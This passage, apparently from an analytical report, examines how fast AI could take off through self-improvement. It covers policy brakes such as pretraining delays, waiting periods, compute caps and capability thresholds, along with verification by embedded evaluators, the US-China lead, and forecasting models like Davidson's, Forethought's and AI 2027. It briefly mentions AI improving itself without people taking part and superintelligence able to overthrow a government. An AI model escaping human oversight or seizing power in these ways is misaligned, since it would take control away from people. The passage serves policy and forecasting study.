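Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models takeoff, judged the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026) reports a median delay of only two to three days in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

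Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks but kept doing research. Its staff and AI agents can use that time to improve algorithms, train existing models further and plan the next run, which will start with better methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that pretraining becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year. At that pace, six weeks of progress cuts the computing needed for a given result by about 10%.

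What Anthropic loses is six weeks of the new model's help. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction *s*. A simple estimate of the delay, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, is

$$\text{delay} \approx 42 \text{ days} \times \frac{s}{1+s}$$

The pause would set research back by 2.4 days if the new model would speed up research by 6%, and by 21 days if it would double the speed. Pausing would therefore slow research far more once each new model made a large difference to it, which is also when a company would be most reluctant to pause. Moving 100 researchers to safety work may have slowed Anthropic more than the pretraining delay did, but the estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay.

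A waiting period for every new model has a larger effect because it slows every round of the loop. Amodei wants a law barring developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for its first 60 to 90 days. The table combines Lifland's medians with figures from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait before each new model does capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
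|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays add up because a model that starts work late also delays its successor. But each wait sets research back by less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by upgrading its research model in small steps.

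Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait for each model would add only about a third of a year. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a five-year delay would require a wait of about two years and five months for each model. This extrapolates far beyond the range Gould and Bostock reported, but it gives an idea of how much stricter a rule would have to be to make a fast takeoff slow.

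### Rules aimed at the loop itself

Requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does would be the easiest rule to introduce. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, have both called for such disclosure to be mandatory. Reports would not slow takeoff by themselves, but they could reveal how strongly AI is speeding up its own development, and a government could write a rule that takes effect when research automation passes a certain level.

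Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, has suggested restricting closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people taking part. This restriction would cap the speed of research if people had to do a substantial share of the work, but it would slow research very little if they only had to approve a plan they barely understood.

Toby Ord lists monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses among the possible measures. A monthly limit has the advantage of applying whatever is causing the acceleration. Anthropic's models gained roughly one point a month on its capability index before October 2025 and about two afterwards, so a limit of one point would restore the earlier pace. But a company could hold back a model's test scores, or save up better algorithms and use them when the rule lapsed.

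The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for research. Chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure, and such a cap could leave enough computing power for customers to keep using existing models. But much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, according to a METR employee, speaking personally, whom Mowshowitz quotes. A cap would work best if experiments need ever more computing power as models improve. A laboratory could still speed up its research under a fixed cap if better algorithms let it run experiments with much less computing power.

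OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on capability instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes their plan for shared standards that would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. The limits would be based partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that these scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning.

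Thresholds of this kind could delay development for a long time or hardly at all, depending on how soon a company can pass the safety test. Amodei, who favours them, thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right and the test accurately measures safety, a threshold could hold back development for many years. An easy test would barely slow development.

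### Could anyone outside tell?

As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its pretraining run, and outsiders may not see the actual one either. The delay probably happened, since Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to check because safety work is exempt and many experiments could count as either safety or capabilities research, so the company has to decide how to classify them.

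Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer so far. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff employee-like access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Evaluators with that access could check when a run started or which model an agent was using. But the access is at the company's discretion, and Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's report on how much AI had sped up its research. Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

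Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei partly answers this in Part 2, where he calls for giving the government the power to block both releases and internal training. Until such a law passes, an evaluator who finds that a company has broken its waiting period can embarrass the company but can't stop it.

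### The lead over China

A slowdown in one country delays takeoff only until developers elsewhere catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed estimate of how long that would take, putting Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. The real gap may be closer to nine months, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months.

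Chinese companies keep up partly by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already paid to test, and buy training environments after the price has fallen. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that training on American outputs cuts that lead by about half. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down too.

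ChinaTalk therefore concludes that the United States could slow its companies considerably and probably stay ahead. If a 16-fold computing advantage accounts for 13 months of the lead, and each of its four doublings contributes equally, halving American computing would shorten the lead by a little over three months. Some of the assumptions are uncertain, including how much Chinese companies learn from American models. Chinese companies may copy less in future, because Anthropic says early evidence suggests new defences have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90–99%.

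The estimated lead of seven to 14 months leaves room for a modest slowdown, but it can't by itself make takeoff last many years. If American companies stopped entirely, Chinese companies would eventually reach the same level and could then carry on, more slowly and with fewer chips. Restraint that outlasts the lead would need either an agreement with China or export controls strict enough to keep Chinese laboratories short of chips.

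The AI Futures Project wants such an agreement. Its plan, published in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* explains that the United States and China would jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years and check that nobody was cheating. Semafor's writer found the plan politically very unrealistic. If talks failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

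Actual cooperation is at a much earlier stage. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but neither measure limits research.

An agreement would also have to last. If it banned large training runs while factories kept making chips and researchers kept finding better algorithms, a laboratory could use all of them at once when the ban ended. Takeoff would then start later but might be faster. A treaty that also limited chip production or research would reduce this danger, but it would be harder to negotiate and much harder to verify.

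### The case against slowing down

Trump opposes a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because its critics wanted to stop it while it was leading China by a lot. He also thinks that fears about AI are overblown. His argument about China is strong against the United States stopping alone for years, and Amodei accepts much of it, since he also rejects a pause that would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The argument is weaker against a delay of a few months, because a large lead makes a short delay less risky, and the ChinaTalk estimates suggest that the United States would keep most of its lead.

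Others suspect the motives of the companies that ask for rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of using fear-mongering to seek "regulatory capture", or rules that would protect Anthropic from competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. But rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends it, because audits and safety reports cost small companies relatively more. Limiting the rules to the few companies with frontier models, as the state laws try to do with revenue thresholds, would remove most of this objection.

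Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that AI becomes safe through open development, and he criticised Amodei for implying that only a few companies could be trusted with it. Openness lets more people find flaws, but it would also spread the methods and models that drive the feedback loop, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Nvidia sells most of the chips that a cap on computing would restrict, so Huang has at least as large a commercial stake as the people he criticises.

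Nathan Lambert, who expects friction to weaken self-improvement considerably, raises a more technical objection. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, he argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes it hard to write a rule about its pace. Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control of AI and thinks this requires a cap on the rate of progress, but he admits that he does not know a good way to set one. This is a serious problem for monthly capability limits. It matters less for a cap on chips, which inspectors can count, or for a waiting period, which they can check against a calendar, although a waiting period still needs some test of which models are new enough to qualify.

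Delay would also postpone whatever good stronger AI could do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and delaying those cures by a year would mean many more deaths. Rodriguez replies that people could still use current models during a halt on more powerful ones, and that current models could still transform science and medicine. That would make up for some of the loss, but some cures may need AI that does not exist yet. People who think catastrophe is unlikely will see even a short delay as a serious loss, while Lifland, who thinks the danger is grave, would accept a delay of many years.

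## How do forecasts of takeoff speed change with these assumptions?

Several groups have built models that estimate how long takeoff would last by quantifying the obstacles to a fast one. Some published estimates give takeoff roughly an even chance of lasting more than three years, but they measure from a point before AI reaches human level. Forecasters who measure from about human level mostly expect a faster takeoff. All the results depend heavily on a few inputs that nobody has measured well, and no model includes law or voluntary restraint.

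### The gap between 20% and 100% automation

In Davidson's 2023 model, the length of takeoff depends mainly on how much harder it is to build AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, and on how fast developers cross that gap. He measured both in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. This would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold each year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold, because investment would rise and AI would do more of the research. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

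There was little evidence for the estimate that AI able to do all human tasks would take 10,000 times more computing to train than AI able to do 20% of them. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and training a network three times larger, with data to match, takes about ten times the computing. If chimps could not do 20% of human tasks, the gap might be as small as tenfold. But language models looked likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the gap could also be larger than 10,000.

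Davidson's odds also depended on the total training needed for full automation, measured in arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms.

| Where the clock runs | Training needed | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | $10^{36}$ (his central estimate) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | About $10^{31}$ | 40% | 70% | 90% |
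| 20% to 100% of AI research | $10^{36}$ | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Takeoff is faster if full automation requires less computation, because developers reach the 20% mark while they can still increase their spending quickly. To get a takeoff of more than ten years, Davidson generally had to assume that full automation needed at least $10^{38}$ operations, a hundred times his central estimate.

Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his model originally put full automation in 2040, but with newer data it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This update corrects the model's growth rates but does not test the 10,000-fold gap.

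Davidson's measure of takeoff ends when AI reaches human level, so his 20% chance of a takeoff longer than ten years covers only the approach to that level. He separately guessed that AI would then reach superintelligence in less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. His 20% estimate therefore offers little support for a slow takeoff in the sense used here.

### How Forethought gets 60% and 20%

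Forethought's simulation of August 2025 starts once AI can do all AI research. It replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and it holds the stock of chips fixed. Software had recently been doubling in efficiency every three months, by a broad measure that counts gains in ability as well as savings in computing. A starting speed-up of 8 shortens the first doubling to about 11 days. The length of each later doubling, *T*, follows from the one before:

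$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p\,(1/r - 1)}$$

Here *r* is the returns parameter and *p* is how strongly the pace of research responds to extra labour. The simulation lowers *r* by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software hits its limits. Even an explosive run therefore slows eventually.

The starting speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, with a middle value of 8. This range is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied that it would be 28 times as fast. The range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2.

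Forethought estimates that software would reach its limits in 6 to 16 years at the recent pace of AI progress. It assumes that training the first automated researchers would take 100 to a million times as much computing as a human brain uses to learn. Once software matched the brain's efficiency, better data and learning methods than the brain's might improve it by another factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. No one has seen software improve by nearly that much, and Forethought's researchers consider this their most uncertain input.

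In 57% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it makes at least ten. A "year of progress" here means a year of gains at the recent pace, from both better software and extra chips. The simulations assume that each contributed half, so making three years of progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement.

A much simpler calculation that assumes no feedback gives almost the same answer. If software keeps improving at its starting speed for the whole year, three years of progress requires a starting speed-up of at least 6, and ten years requires at least 20. Given the range that Forethought chose, the chances of reaching those speed-ups are 60% and 17%. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and those that slow down nearly cancel out, so the headline figures mostly reflect the guess about the starting speed-up.

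Feedback matters more for shorter bursts of progress. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years of progress within four months and a 12% chance of ten years of progress in the same period. Without feedback, those chances would be 21% and zero.

Low inputs produce a very mild result. With a starting speed-up of 2 and an *r* of 0.4, the first three doublings take about 1.5, 2 and 2.8 months. The fourth takes more than three months, so after about half a year software progress is slower than it was before AI took over.

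The simulation leaves out several things that could slow progress. It includes no pauses to check the AI's work, and it assumes that labour and computing substitute for each other well enough that a shortage of chips never caps the pace. It also leaves out new chips, which would speed progress up. When Forethought included the time needed to retrain models, the results barely changed. In a version where AI gradually takes over research, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%, probably because that version used more generous values for *r* and the distance to the limits.

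### AI 2027 and its revisions

AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its writers mostly expected this to happen later. Eli Lifland, one of them, had a median date of 2030 for AI that could outperform a company's best programmers.

The calculation behind the scenario estimated how long people would need to get from one AI milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. With its central inputs, each doubling of that speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The group's next model, from December 2025, has three stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. Further gains in coding soon matter little because the laboratory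 runs short of chips for experiments. The model's fastest takeoffs happen when AI's research taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

With Lifland's central inputs, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up would take 1.2 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take almost nine years at this ratio, compared with 13 months at a ratio of 0.7. But the ratio was below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and the model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which makes takeoff faster than the ratio alone suggests.

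The model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. That left a 40% chance that the transition would take more than three years, one of the few published figures for anything like a slow takeoff. Since the forecast counts from automated coding, some of those years would come before AI reached human level in general.

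The new model also put full automation of coding about five years later than the old one, mostly because it added obstacles that the old one had left out or underestimated. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to AI speeding up research less before coding was fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, the need for computing power to run experiments added another, and other changes to the inputs accounted for the rest. In January, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence.

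The dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also changed the model to include the time that training runs take, which lowered its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

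METR's November study of Anthropic changed the forecast dates much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They all now expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

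Lifland and colleagues based the 2027 date on several estimates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's chart of automated research tasks gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The median was February 2027 among the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure.

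That last date deserves the least weight, because the observation showed that something was wrong with the model or with the estimate of 1.7, and the method relies on the few runs that happened to fit. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. The straight-line estimates are more robust, but they only cover when AI might take over research, not how fast it would improve afterwards.

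### How AI 2027's dated predictions have done

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They calculated that if that pace continued, takeoff, which takes one year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, more data had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

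The August review was more mixed. Lifland and colleagues thought the scenario had been right about the automation of coding in early 2026 and roughly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted it would, and American laboratories were less secure than predicted. AI's effect on the speed of research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario's schedule.

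In November the same measure appeared to be five months ahead of schedule. AI may have become much more useful to researchers in those three months, but such a large change also suggests that at least one of the estimates was poor. At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, AI's contribution to the speed-up would also be well below 1.7.

The grades so far cover only the period before takeoff, which the scenario placed in 2027. They don't test its most important prediction, the takeoff, and a forecast that was right about the earlier period could still be wrong about that.

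### What surveys and individual forecasters expect

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median forecast was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

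The survey then asked how test results would change those answers. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Superhuman scores on day-long research tasks would hardly have changed the forecasts, because many respondents already expected such scores by 2027. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

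Even if AI could do month-long research projects better than people, both groups thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would not triple in speed before 2029. The tripling could still come in 2030, so this is not an 80% chance of a slow takeoff. The sample was also tiny, and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Paul Christiano earlier gave a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff in the growth of the world economy. In November 2026 he gave the same odds that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The new forecast is much bolder because takeoff would have to begin and largely finish within that year.

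Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives a much wider range. He puts a 25% chance on AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, because nobody knows whether it would fizzle out or "go vertical" when a laboratory has far more talent than computing power.

### Where each condition enters the models

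The table shows how the three main models represent the conditions for a slow takeoff. Entries for the AI Futures Project use Lifland's central inputs from December 2025 unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Model | What represents it | Value that gives a slow result | Value its makers favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities stay in some domains | None | Not represented | – | – |
| AI cannot do all AI research | Davidson | Extra effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% automation | Far above 10,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
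| AI cannot do all AI research | Forethought | Not represented: AI does all the research from the start | – | – |
| Improvements get harder to find | Forethought | *r* | Well below 1 | 1.2 |
| Improvements get harder to find | Forethought | Distance to the limits of software | 6 years of progress or less | 11 years |
| AI's research taste improves too slowly to keep up | AI Futures Project | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Above 1, with slow growth in chips | 1.2 (0.7 in AI 2027) |
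| Computing power is scarce | Davidson | Training needed for full automation | $10^{38}$ operations or more | $10^{36}$ |
| Computing power is scarce | Forethought | Starting speed-up | About 2 | 8 |
| Each turn takes a long time | Forethought | Retraining, in one version | Training runs that can't get shorter | Runs halve in length when the pace doubles |
| Each turn takes a long time | Lifland and colleagues | A simulated training run, since August 2026 | Long runs | No single published value |
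| Deliberate restraint | None | Not represented | – | – |

The most important technical omission from these models is whether skills transfer between domains. Davidson's gap allows for AI being better at some tasks than others, but not for skills that fail to carry over. Forethought treats capability as a single quantity, and the AI Futures Project converts skill at AI research into general ability using a rule it calls very rough. According to Transformer, AI 2027 rests on the assumption that AI able to automate its own research would soon learn most other work too. If that assumption is wrong, a model could correctly predict an explosion in research ability and still be wrong about takeoff.

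Forecasters sometimes adjust their results by hand for things their models omit. Lifland moved his forecast dates later, partly because the model did not include data shortages. Brendan Halstead limited the length of some simulated takeoffs because he thought long ones would be rarer once AI could speed up chip production. He gave each run an equal chance of having no maximum length or a maximum of ten, five or two years, so half of his simulated takeoffs could not last more than five years, regardless of the rest of the model.

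Since August the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 is a proposal to governments, so it doesn't contradict a forecast of 2027.

### Why people with the same data disagree

Forecasters can agree on past progress and still extend it differently. Epoch AI tested several curves on four measures of AI capability and found that progress had sped up on three. Two separate straight lines, the second steeper than the first, predicted those three best. Someone who extends the steeper line expects fast, steady progress, while someone who sees the start of an upward curve expects a takeoff. In December 2025, Kokotajlo considered both and leaned towards a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, which would fade once reinforcement learning used most of the computing power available for training.

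Forecasters also rely on different evidence. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, and Christiano both compare AI research with mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly. However, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano considers machine learning messier and more dependent on computing power. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, gives more weight to measurements of the current feedback loop, which he thinks is far too weak to cause runaway progress. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

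Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of this kind, so there is no track record to help settle whose judgement to trust. They also find that the most influential models have had little independent testing. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought that arguments about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the inputs, and he expected little new evidence within a year. METR's study of Anthropic then changed his group's forecast more than anything else had.

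When many forecasts move after the same report, their agreement is weak evidence. Mowshowitz argued in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that people should have changed their views months earlier, and that some were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration produce very different dates.

### When the brakes share a cause

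Forecasters can estimate the chance of a slow takeoff by multiplying the probabilities for each obstacle only if the obstacles are independent. Suppose there are five obstacles, and each has a 20% chance of being strong enough to keep takeoff slow on its own. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of a slow takeoff. But if all five depend on the same underlying fact, they hold or fail together, and the chance of a slow takeoff is only 20%.

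If a slow takeoff needs several obstacles at once, treating them as independent can instead make it seem too unlikely. Suppose it needs low returns to research, a small initial burst and slow growth in chips, and each has a 50% chance. The chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if they always occur together.

Some of these inputs share a cause. In Forethought's formulas, the relative importance of labour and computing affects both *r* and the starting speed-up. With equal weights, *r* is 1.2 and the formula gives a starting speed-up of about 15. If labour has only a quarter of the weight and nothing else changes, *r* falls to 0.6 and the speed-up to about 4. So if experiments matter more than thinking, the burst is smaller and fades sooner. The simulation draws *r* and the effect of parallel labour independently, because the best evidence is about *r* itself. This is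 defensible, but it probably understates the chance of both very fast and very slow outcomes.

The AI Futures Project builds some of these links into its model. An AI that improves quickly at coding is also likely to improve quickly at research taste, so early takeoffs tend to be fast. In the December 2025 model, 17% of all runs accelerated at least as sharply as the AI 2027 scenario, compared with 35% of the runs that had superhuman coding in 2027.

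Kokotajlo was unsure whether takeoff would be slower if AI took longer to reach human level. More chips will have accumulated by then, and the first methods that work may use computing power so inefficiently that they can be improved a lot. An obstacle that delayed takeoff by ten years could therefore make it faster once it began.
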